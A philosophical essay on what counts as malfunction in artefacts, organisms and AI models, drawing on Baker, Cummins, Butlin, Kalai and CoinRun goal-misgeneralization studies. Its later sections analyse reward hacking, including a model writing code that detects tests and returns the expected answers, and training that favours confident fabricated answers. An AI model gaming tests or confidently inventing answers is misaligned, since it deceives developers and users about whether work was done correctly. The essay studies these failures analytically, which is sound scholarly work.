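Prediction errors occur when the model's output differs from the truth. Buda and colleagues regard these as inevitable, and they explain why with a standard formula from statistics:

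Y = F(X) + ε

Here X is the input, Y is the true answer, F is the rule that connects them, and ε is the influence of everything unobserved. The model only approximates F, because it learns from a limited number of examples. Some errors come from the gap between this approximation and F, which more data or better training might narrow. Others come from ε, and no model can remove them. Suppose two customers send the assistant the same message, but one bought her coat in a sale and has no right to return it. An assistant that sees only the message cannot reliably answer both correctly. Baker's definition would excuse such errors, though the shop would have to explain why the assistant couldn't look up the order.

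A justification error occurs when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. Buda and colleagues cite a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. The wolves in the training pictures often stood in snow, and the model learned to rely on the background. It could label a test picture correctly while ignoring the animal. By Baker's definition, the classifier doesn't malfunction when it does this, because it performs its intended function. But it has a fault, which will cause a failure when somebody shows it a dog in the snow.

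Even with all three kinds of error in hand, Buda and colleagues think the account leaves out the people who use the system. They add two kinds of miscomputation, their word for computational error:

- *Implementation miscomputation* occurs when the data, the training or the model carries out the designer's intention badly.
- *Instruction miscomputation* occurs when the output conflicts with what the end user asked for.

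Their main example comes from 64 tests of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator between August 2024 and May 2025. When they asked for a person holding a spoon or a fork, they got realistic pictures of varied people. When they asked for a person holding a knife, they got male cartoon characters, one of them a tomato, holding wooden spoons. When they added "in the kitchen" to the knife request, they got realistic pictures with knives.

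Buda and colleagues suspect that an automatic safeguard against violent or racially biased images explains the pictures, although they could not inspect the system. The wooden spoons are clearly an instruction miscomputation, as the user asked for a knife. Buda and colleagues also count the pictures as an implementation miscomputation, because of the cartoon style and the missing women. This second classification is less certain, because if Microsoft wanted the safeguard to keep knives out of pictures unless the context was harmless, some of what the user experienced as an error was what the designer intended.

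### Products that do not work

Gabriel and colleagues define AI assistants by what they are for rather than what they can do. This choice affects what counts as a malfunction. If the definition required the ability to plan, a product that could not plan would fall outside it instead of counting as a bad assistant. They also separate malfunctioning from functioning improperly. The distinction between dysfunction and misfunction suggests one way to draw that line. An assistant that gets a customer's refund wrong dysfunctions, while one that gets the refund right but discloses somebody else's address in the process misfunctions.

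A definition by function still needs a way to establish what the function is. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find fault with each of the obvious ones. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because a vendor can choose a specification that doesn't solve the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product is too broad, because it adds every ethical objection to AI to the question of whether the product works.

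They therefore classify failures instead. From a database of over 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted these by the element or cause of the failure and illustrated the categories with well-known cases.

| Family | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Software meant to infer from a face whether someone is a criminal |
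| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, for which the developers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness; adversarial attack; unanticipated interactions | A Google search model that answered a query about what to do during a seizure with advice on what not to do |
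| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor, a company that advertised AI bookkeeping while accountants did most of the work by hand |

Raji and colleagues differ from Baker on impossible tasks. Baker would put the face-reading software with the perpetual motion machine and deny that it malfunctions, whereas Raji and colleagues put it first on their list. Both classifications make sense, because they serve different purposes. Baker wants to know whether something has gone wrong with an artefact that could have worked, which is what a repairer needs to know. Raji and colleagues want to know whether a product should be on sale, and for them a function that nothing could perform is the worst case. If products were criticised only for malfunctioning in Baker's sense, the least defensible ones would therefore escape criticism.

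Their cases also give reason to doubt the requirement of a competent operator. Records showed that Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. Raji and colleagues argue that designers can provide instructions, warnings or error messages to prevent misuse, and that a system without them does not function properly, even if its vendor says it was never meant for such photographs.

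Users may also be unaware of a designer's use plan. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The testers used the default confidence threshold, and Amazon objected that police should set it at 95% or 99%. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the setting. If a designer's predictions amount to a promise, it is fair to judge Rekognition by the plan that Amazon actually communicated to its customers.

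### Whose intention counts

Houkes and Vermaas ask whether every user can give an artefact a function or only engineers can. They give priority to designers but use the term broadly. It includes Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who later adapted it for general communication, and a parent who thinks of using a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child. Houkes and Vermaas still want a theory to distinguish an artefact's few enduring proper functions from its passing accidental ones, so one parent's idea would not make baby monitoring a proper function of every telephone.

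Uses can move from one group to the other. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man who took up painting in 2000 using the drawing tools in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. The developers eventually promoted the technique and released better tools for it. In 2000, poor drawing tools would not have made Excel a worse spreadsheet, but once the developers had promoted the technique, a user might reasonably have been disappointed by them. Also in 2000, a student in Manila used another feature of Microsoft's software to write the ILOVEYOU virus, and the developers responded by blocking the feature by default in files from the internet.

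Buda and colleagues hold that an unforeseen use is a miscomputation only when the specification explicitly forbids it. This rule counts the artist's use as correct computation, but it also implies that the first computers infected by ILOVEYOU were computing correctly. It would be better to treat the question as open when the specification doesn't mention a use, and to ask what the designers would have said about that use had they thought of it.

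In the refund case, the maker, the shop and the customer have intentions about different items. The maker designed the model and set its specification. The shop designed the system on its website by choosing the model, writing the prompt and inviting customers to ask about refunds. It intended the system to apply the shop's policy. The customer designed nothing, but the shop's invitation justifies her in expecting correct answers, though not a refund.

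The verdict depends on whether the maker, in its use plan, told shops to supply their own policy. If it did, the shop's system malfunctions and the model doesn't. If the maker instead sold the model as already knowing the policy, the shop did nothing wrong and the model itself seems to fall short. Every copy shares the shortfall, so Floridi and colleagues would call it a design error, while under Baker's definition the wrong answers are malfunctions as long as correct ones were possible. The previous version's 85 matters only if the maker promised an improvement. The 99 after further training shows that a better assistant was possible, but nobody had promised to supply it.

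The assistant's confident tone when it is wrong is more like the scorched floor. Customers believe confident answers that they might have checked if the assistant had sounded hesitant. This is a misfunction if a comparable assistant could admit its doubts and be just as useful. The maker presumably never intended the tone, although it paid the raters who rewarded it. On an account based on intention, what the raters rewarded is a cause of the problem but not part of the standard for judging the assistant.

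## What a model was trained to do

The people who rated the refund assistant's answers rewarded a confident tone without intending to mislead anybody. On a historical account, selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood without anyone intending it. Training also keeps some of a model's dispositions and weakens others because of what they do. If that is enough to create functions, a model could have functions its makers never intended, and could perform them well while disappointing its users.

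### How far training resembles selection

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same input, say eight answers to one question about a refund. A rater, a reward model or an ordinary program scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The differences among the eight answers are the variation, the scores select among them, and the adjusted parameters retain the result.

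Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes natural selection and learning in the same general terms. Both involve an entity in an environment, inputs to the entity, outputs that affect the environment, and feedback that determines which of the entity's features persist. In natural selection the entity is a population and the features are traits. In learning it is a system, such as a neural network, and the features are its dispositions or combinations of its parameters. Butlin holds that a feature's function is to do whatever caused the feedback to stabilise it.

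He draws here on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions rather than looking for one rule that covers all functions. A single rule can easily assign functions to things that have none, as Wright's did to the rust on the bolt. Shea includes learning among the processes because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly.

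Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. Training usually has no population, since the developer repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters. Garson requires items that share a resource and thereby affect one another's chances of lasting. A model's possible answers to a question may meet this requirement, because their probabilities must add up to one, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. But the competitors are then dispositions to give answers, which makes it harder to see how any particular parameter could have a function.

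Training also differs from evolution in how variants arise. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, but a supervised learning algorithm compares the model's output with the correct one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes that change. This difference has limited importance, since a disposition that results is still there because of what it does, but it suggests that "selection" is a loose word for the process.

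A more serious problem is that training spreads credit for a good output over billions of parameters. The same parameters help to answer refund questions and to translate French, so an adjustment that improves one ability may accidentally change the other. Some of what training leaves in a model is therefore a by-product with no function of its own, like the weight of a polar bear's warm coat. So a historical account seems to work better for a model's general dispositions, such as answering confidently, than for its parts.

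These functions depend partly on developers' intentions, because developers choose the score. But a score may reward things the developers did not want, and training keeps whatever raises the score. So the training history and the developers' intentions can set different standards for the same model.

### Functions and goals

Butlin asks which trained systems are agents, starting from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a system acts when it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state is correlated with something in the environment. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever its visual system enters the state correlated with red pellets. The correlation helps explain why the bird learned to do this, so its pecking counts as an action.

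Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 model that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions. Some internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Like a heart, AlexNet has a function, which is to classify images, but it doesn't pursue any goal.

He finds what is missing in the contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a number, the reward, and its output helps to determine what it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts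 this estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is DQN's current estimate for the best move available next. Suppose a move earns no points, so that R is 0, but leads to a position where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate for the move was 4, the formula gives 9 − 4 = 5. DQN then raises its estimate of the move, although the move itself scored nothing.

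Training thus gives actions credit for the later rewards they made possible. Butlin argues that a system trained in this way produces outputs because they contribute to later reward, and that this gives the whole system a goal. AlexNet cannot have a goal, because its training took no account of what happened after it labelled an image.

The difference affects what we should count as a shortfall. A wrong label is a shortfall whatever happens next, but a move that loses points may be right if it leads to a higher total. Butlin says that models trained only to predict text have functions without goals, because their outputs in training never affect their later inputs. It is less clear how his account applies to a model trained on ratings of whole answers. If each answer is one output, there is no later input for it to affect. If each word is an output, it affects all the words after it, and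 the rating evaluates the whole sequence. Either way, the training would give the model functions, and a model needs only functions, not goals, to malfunction.

### Several histories in one model

Developers rarely train a model with only one score. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists text prediction, fine-tuning, human ratings and, for the most advanced systems, a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

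These stages can favour different answers to the same question. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the shop allows 14 days. If most shops on the internet allow 30, text prediction favours "30 days". Raters who don't know the shop's policy may favour whichever answer sounds most confident. A program that checks answers against the policy favours "14 days".

Early training may still explain what a model does now, even if one defines what it was trained to do by the latest stage of training, just as one judges the function of the blind cave fish's eyes by recent selection. Brown and Young trained small agents to find objects in mazes, each with a colour and a shape. Some agents had a single target, while others had one target in the first stage of training and another in the second. They then tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of them unlike anything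 in training.

Features of the first target still influenced the agents' choices after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the response to it, and the agents learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. The experiments were deliberately simple, and a language model may behave differently. Still, if a function is supposed to explain why a disposition exists, we cannot ignore an early training stage just because another followed it.

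It seems better to allow a model several functions at once, as Garson does for the brain of someone addicted to cocaine. A model can then perform one function while failing at another. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a possible example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards it was less well calibrated. This change is damage with respect to the function of predicting text, but it may not be damage with respect to the function the later training gave the model.

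### Why models give confident false answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that predicting text leads a model to make false statements even if everything in the training text is true. They compare generating statements with sorting them. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. We can use a model to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that

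generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in text of that kind. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

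A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The ratio of valid responses to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19% of its own birthday answers will be false.

True birthdays are hard to distinguish from false ones because no pattern connects people with dates. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. For 100 million training examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the corrections to this rule are about two percentage points.

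A model could avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly, since people who write "she was born on" usually give a date next. Text prediction therefore favours plausible dates, but it doesn't favour false ones as such, because the true date would always have scored better. A pretrained model that invents a birthday is like the anti-aircraft missile that misses although nothing is wrong with it.

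Later training could reward a model for admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

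*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The paper also reports a test of a simple remedy on four more capable models, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. All four gave fewer false answers, but their accuracy fell too, for example from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4. A developer choosing between versions on accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

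Choosing between versions of a model is also a kind of selection. In one respect it is closer to natural selection than training is, because the versions form a population of rivals. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. But if a developer kept one version because its guesses raised its accuracy, that would help to explain why the model guesses, even if no step in its training rewarded guessing. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, goes further in a talk, arguing that later training itself penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

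The argument shows that developers have an incentive to keep models that guess, but we would need development records to know whether any particular developer discarded a more cautious version for this reason. OpenAI says it ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, whereas accuracy scores count the last two the same. A developer's choice of test may therefore have favoured the wild guesses that the developer least wanted.

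### The coin and the end of the level

Scores can leave a function unclear even when they reward exactly what the designer wants. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

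"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The paper's formal definition compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a device without one. In a test on a small grid, the estimated probability of goal pursuit was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, but only 0.07 for the path of a program that got stuck. Getting stuck is a failure of ability, unlike competently running past a coin that the agent was trained to reach.

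To call the agent's behavior "misgeneralization" is to assume that it was supposed to reach the coin. The designers clearly intended this, but it is less clear that training made it the standard. Only the coin gave points, so training arguably selected for reaching coins. But moving right also contributed to the points in every level, because it brought the agent to the coin. As with the goslings, a nearer and a more distant effect always occurred together, and nothing in the training record makes one of them *the* function. The agent performed perfectly if its function was to move right and failed if it was to reach the coin, though even then the conditions were so unlike those of its training that we might not call it defective.

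Only further tests showed what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. Yet the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned something different from the component that chooses actions, even though both had the same training record.

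Another experiment was similarly ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. The rewards alone did not favour either feature, so the different results presumably came from differences in the networks or the environments.

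Developers can often remove the ambiguity by including training levels where the coin is not at the end. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), some training methods can make more use of the few levels that distinguish the two goals, which in some cases prevents goal misgeneralization. Once an agent loses points by ignoring the coin, the historical account gives much better grounds for saying that the agent's function is to collect coins.

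An experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) fits the account less well. Its agent continued to learn in levels where the coin had been moved, but received no information about rewards there. It reportedly came to pursue the coin, although it had never been rewarded more for reaching the coin than for reaching the end of the level. Its preference for the coin must have come from how the learning algorithm worked, so if the agent's function was to collect coins, the rewards alone cannot have given it that function.

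### High scores for unwanted behaviour

An agent that runs past the coin gets a low score, whereas a model that hacks its reward gets a high score by doing something its designers did not want. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the model writes code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. If training rewarded this trick, the model is disposed to use it because it passed the tests. The model is then functioning properly if we judge it by its training history, but malfunctioning if we judge it by what the developer intended.

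Flawed scores could have the same effect on answers to questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if a reward model favours length and confidence over accuracy, training will shift a language model towards detailed fabrications. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 use language models to mark answers, and these may sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right. In the SimpleQA result, the model that made more errors got the higher accuracy score, although the test's designers did not intend accuracy to be its headline figure. Benchmark results are weaker evidence than a record of rewards during training would be, because a benchmark may play no direct part in training.

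A defender of the historical account could use Millikan's idea of derived functions to argue that the coding trick is not proper functioning. Training is a process people designed, and its function is to produce models that write working code. On this view, training failed when it strengthened the trick, so the trick did not acquire a function. But this makes the model's functions depend on what the developer wanted from training, and the model no longer has functions of its own.

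It seems more consistent to accept that the trick has a function and that the fault is in the score. This also helps the engineer choose the right repair, since more training with the same score would only strengthen the trick. But reward hacking is among the things people most want to call a malfunction, and to do so they would need to appeal to the developer's intention as well as the training history.

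A trick that first appears after training is harder to classify. Training never rewarded the trick itself, so it has a function only if it is an instance of something more general that training did reward, such as passing whatever check comes next. Asking whether training selected for anything so general is the same kind of question as asking whether it selected for reaching coins or for moving right.

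### Identical models with different histories

Suppose two developers train refund assistants that end up with exactly the same parameters. One developer's raters rewarded confident answers, whether right or wrong. The other developer's raters checked every answer against the policy and rewarded only correct ones. Both assistants now confidently tell a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat, when she has 14. If the training history sets the standard, the first assistant is performing a function and the second is failing at one, even though no test of their behaviour or inspection of their parameters could distinguish them.

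Separate training runs would almost never produce identical parameters by chance, and a copy of a model presumably inherits the original's history. But a similar case could arise with a single model. A developer might add a stage of training with a new score on which the model already does so well that the algorithm leaves its parameters unchanged. If retention can create functions, the model may have acquired one without changing.

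Butlin discusses a related case, in which two systems behave the same way but may have different parameters. Once we know how a reinforcement learning system acts in every state, we can use supervised learning to train another system to do the same. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the later effects of its outputs. He also accepts that an accidental duplicate of a human being would not be an agent at first, so he would presumably accept that models with identical parameters can have different functions.

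Two identical things can have different functions, as when one lump of iron is a paperweight and another is a doorstop. A more serious difficulty is that the two assistants' different histories make no difference to what they will do, or even to how they would respond to the same further training. So once we know their parameters, their history doesn't help us predict their behaviour. It does help each developer decide what to correct. One should change what the raters reward, while the other needs to find out why rewarding correct answers did not work.

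### The refund assistant's confident errors

In the original refund case, we might learn more from the rating records than we did from the CoinRun levels, because confident answers are sometimes wrong and hesitant ones sometimes right. Suppose the raters often had to choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one. If they usually preferred the confident answer, training selected for confidence, and by that history the assistant functions properly when it confidently tells a customer something false. If they preferred the right answer whenever they could recognise it, training selected for correctness, though only as well as the raters could judge it. The false answers would then be failures, though raters who had never seen the shop's policy could not have recognised many of them as false.

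Neither finding would excuse the maker for missing its own specification of 95. The shop never agreed to be bound by the raters' preferences and probably never knew about them. But the finding would matter to an engineer trying to remove the ten errors. If the raters preferred confident answers to correct ones, collecting more ratings from the same people would probably make the assistant worse.

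## Functions fixed by what a thing can do

Capacity accounts define a part's function by how it helps explain what a larger system can do. To explain how a shop settles refund queries at midnight, for example, we can look at what its AI assistant does there and ignore the assistant's training history, because two assistants with identical parameters behave identically, whatever their makers rewarded. On these accounts, it is easy to identify the function of a working part, but notoriously hard to explain how a broken part can have one.

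### Cummins's definition

Robert Cummins started from the way scientists explain what a complicated system can do. They break its capacity into simpler capacities, find the parts that have them, and show how the parts work together. Cummins called this functional analysis. In his definition of 1975, a thing x has the function of φ-ing in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

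- x is capable of φ-ing in S; and
- A explains S's capacity to ψ adequately and appropriately, and does so partly by citing x's capacity to φ.

Let S be the circulatory system and ψ be carrying oxygen, hormones and waste around the body. A is the account in a physiology textbook, which explains that the system does this by pumping blood, directing its flow, and passing materials through the walls of small vessels. The heart does the pumping, so x is the heart and φ is pumping blood. The heart can also thump, but the thumping isn't needed to explain how oxygen is carried around the body. A physiologist can then explain the pumping by what muscle cells and nerve fibres can do.

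Biologists sometimes find functions this way. Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, discusses the thymus, which people long thought had no function. In the early 1960s researchers removed it from newborn rats and rabbits and saw what went wrong as the animals grew. They inferred, without offering an evolutionary argument, that the thymus produces lymphocytes, cells the immune system needs. A historical theorist can reply, as Millikan does about Harvey, that people may discover a function without knowing what makes it a function. But the experiment would have explained just as much about the immune system if the thymus had first appeared only a generation earlier.

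On Cummins's definition, the first heart that ever pumped had a function, Swampman's heart has one, and a new prototype has one as soon as it works. The definition has difficulty with a prototype that doesn't work, because such a prototype lacks the capacity that would give it a function.

### The argument that nothing can malfunction

Most philosophers who write about functions have accepted some version of the following argument:

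1. If a thing has the function of φ-ing, it is capable of φ-ing.
2. If a thing malfunctions with respect to φ-ing, it has the function of φ-ing but is not capable of φ-ing.
3. So a thing that malfunctions both is and is not capable of φ-ing.
4. So nothing malfunctions.

Premise 1 is the first clause of Cummins's definition. Premise 2 is the ordinary thought that a ruined engine is still for driving. Millikan used the argument against Cummins, who accepted that nothing can malfunction under his definition.

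The argument also applies to broken things that still work a little, as they usually do, if we describe the capacity more exactly. Most failing hearts still pump, though too weakly for the body's needs. If the heart's function is to pump *at a certain efficiency*, a failing heart is not capable of that. Similarly, the refund assistant can answer refund questions, but as deployed it doesn't seem capable of getting 95 in 100 right.

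### Denying that a broken thing has the function

Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, more or less accepts the conclusion. In his view, a can opener that can't open cans may have the *intended* function or the *typical* function of opening them, but it doesn't have the function without such a qualification. Davies, who also argued that descent cannot make a useless heart malfunction, is more sceptical. He holds that when we call something dysfunctional, we project our own desires and expectations onto it, and that such talk has no legitimate role in scientific explanation.

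This may be a small concession for artefacts. Franssen and Floridi both base malfunction partly on what people have reason to want or expect, and a shop that paid for 95 right answers can accept that its complaint rests on an expectation. The view is harder to accept in biology and medicine, where malfunctions seem to explain things. For example, a patient gets tired on the stairs because her heart is failing. Davies could reply that she gets tired because too little blood reaches her muscles, and that the word "failing" only expresses our disappointment.

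That reply is fairly good, but it misses the difference between an injured part and a healthy one that lacks the same function. Neither a canary's broken wing nor an ostrich's healthy wing contributes to flight. If we say only that both lack this function, our account of flight treats them alike, even though only the canary's wing needs a splint.

### Standards taken from what is typical

Boorse gets the missing standard by comparing an organism with others of the same species, sex and age group. A heart's normal function is what hearts in that group typically contribute to survival and reproduction. Rubner develops this idea by defining the function of a type of item as a typical way that items of that type contribute to a given goal of the larger system in given circumstances. For example, polar bear fur has the function of reducing heat loss in the Arctic, but not in the tropics.

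Rubner attributes functions to types and sorts items into types by their structure, origin and position in the body. A heart that cannot pump is therefore still a heart, and it has the function of pumping because it belongs to a type whose members typically contribute by pumping. Rubner thus rejects premise 1 for individual items but keeps something like it for types.

For Rubner, the heart's pumping "contributes" to circulation only if the circulatory system is more likely to do its job when the heart pumps at an appropriate rate than when it pumps at an inappropriate one. He gives 65 to 74 beats a minute as the appropriate range for a resting adult, and allows a different range for athletes. Thumping also meets this condition, because the heart thumps whenever it pumps, so he also requires a causal connection. Silencing a heart without affecting its pumping would not make the circulation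 worse, whereas a heart that thumped without pumping would be useless.

Most sperm never fertilise an egg, so what counts as "typical" depends on the comparison class, and Rubner's contains only the items that do contribute. Suppose ten sperm in a hundred fertilise eggs, but two of them enter the same egg, which almost always prevents a successful pregnancy. Eight sperm have then contributed to producing offspring, and all eight did so by fertilising, so fertilising is their function.

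The same restriction separates functions from lucky benefits. An irregular heartbeat may save a patient's life by leading a doctor to a diagnosis, but few of the hearts that keep people alive do so in this way, even in a doctor's surgery. Rubner argues that Garson and Piccinini cannot exclude this benefit, because their 2014 definition requires only a more than negligible chance of contributing in a given way. If the chance were negligible, doctors would have little reason to listen to hearts at routine examinations.

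On Rubner's account, an item malfunctions if it would not make its typical contribution even in the relevant circumstance, unless the inability comes from a trade-off. A fasting person's stomach is not malfunctioning, because it would digest food if she ate, but a stomach paralysed by a paracetamol overdose is. A healthy stomach may digest as slowly as the paralysed one after hard exercise, but only because of a trade-off in which the body sends blood to the muscles instead. Rubner takes the idea of a trade-off from Piccinini and uses it where other accounts appeal to normal conditions.

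Neander raised the best-known objection to statistical standards. If enough people caught the same disease, its effects would become normal, and people who had it would no longer count as sick. Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, makes the same point about toxins and changes of diet that affect everyone. He adds that what is typical may depend on things unrelated to health. For example, the number of people who speak Mandarin depends largely on schooling, and a change in schooling should not make anyone less healthy.

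Rubner notes that Neander was criticising an early version of Boorse's theory. Rubner's own definition seems to survive the simplest form of her objection. If a disease stopped nine hearts in ten from contributing, the tenth would still contribute by pumping. Pumping would remain typical of the hearts that contribute, and the other nine would malfunction.

The choice of comparison class is a more general problem. Hundertmark argues that a broad class mixes individuals for whom different standards are reasonable. Dividing it by handedness, native language and so on requires a reason for each division, and the classes soon become too small to show what is typical. He contrasts cars of one model, which share a specification, with custom-built machines, which don't. Comparing a car with others of its model is informative because the specification sets out what all of them should do. If this is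 right, typicality is evidence of a standard but doesn't determine it.

AI products seem to support his view. Copies of the refund assistant share its errors, so one would have to compare it with other companies' assistants. But if all of those invented return periods too, inventing them would be typical, and the shop would still seem to have grounds for complaint.

### The missing conditions in "capable"

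Brandon Conley, whose criticism of Garson came up earlier, argued in 2023 that the argument against malfunction is invalid. He compares it with an absurd argument about carburettors, the parts that mixed air and fuel in older car engines. A mechanic finds that a carburettor can't mix them in the right ratio, but says she can repair it so that it will. The absurd argument is that nothing can do what it is incapable of doing, so the carburettor must have been capable all along. It would then be both capable and incapable of mixing air and fuel correctly.

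The mistake is to overlook that the carburettor is capable of mixing correctly if someone repairs it and incapable if nobody does. Conley finds the same mistake in the argument against malfunction. A heart can have the function of pumping efficiently and still malfunction, because the function requires it to be capable of this under some conditions, and malfunction requires it to be incapable of this under normal conditions.

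According to Conley, a capacity that appears only with treatment still counts towards a heart's function because it explains what the whole system can do. If a heart pumps efficiently only with medication, the circulation carries enough oxygen only with medication. The analysis explains healthy and sick systems in the same way, except for the conditions it attaches to each.

To make this precise, Conley distinguishes three elements of a capacity. Its *manifestation* is what the item does, such as pumping or dissolving. Its *triggering conditions* are those under which the item would do it. Its *basis conditions* are what must already be true for the item to have the capacity. Sugar dissolves (manifestation) when it is in water (trigger) because its molecules have a certain structure (basis). He writes the relation in a short form and a full form:

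triggering conditions ⇒ manifestation

(triggering conditions & basis conditions) → manifestation

Basis conditions are often internal and triggers often external, but not always. Sitting near the salt is an external basis condition for being able to pass it, and hunger is an internal trigger for searching for food.

The same condition can be a trigger in one conversation and a basis condition in another. Conley imagines two rockets of the same design, each built to launch when someone presses its red button. One has fuel and the other has an empty tank. When a supervisor asks whether maintenance on the empty rocket is finished, an engineer says that it can launch, since they only have to fill the tank and press the button. Then a villain runs for the button, and the supervisor is relieved that the rocket can't launch. Fuel is a trigger in the first conversation, where it is one of the things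 still to be supplied, and a basis condition that the rocket doesn't meet in the second.

Conley treats two capacities as equivalent if they have the same manifestation and the same total list of conditions, however one divides the list between triggers and bases. The capacities of a healthy heart and a failing one are equivalent in this sense:

| | Triggering conditions | Basis conditions |
|---|---|---|
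| Healthy heart | Blood arrives; nerve signals arrive | The heart is strong enough for the blood pressure |
| Failing heart | Blood arrives; nerve signals arrive; the heart becomes strong enough for the blood pressure | None of those listed |

The list excludes medication and surgery because they are ways of bringing about the third condition. If it included them, the two hearts' lists would differ, and their capacities would not be equivalent.

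He then ranks the capacities within such a class. One capacity is lower than another if its triggering conditions include all of the other's and more. The failing heart's capacity is therefore lower than the healthy heart's. People judge items against one privileged capacity in the class, D\*. An item malfunctions if it has the function of φ-ing and its highest capacity to φ in the class is lower than D\*. This means that a malfunctioning item needs more conditions in place than D\* requires before it will do its job.

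This answers the argument while keeping Cummins's first clause. It also distinguishes the two wings, at least if the list includes an unbroken bone but not a rebuilt ostrich. The repair doesn't have to be possible in practice, so a heart with an incurable defect can still malfunction.

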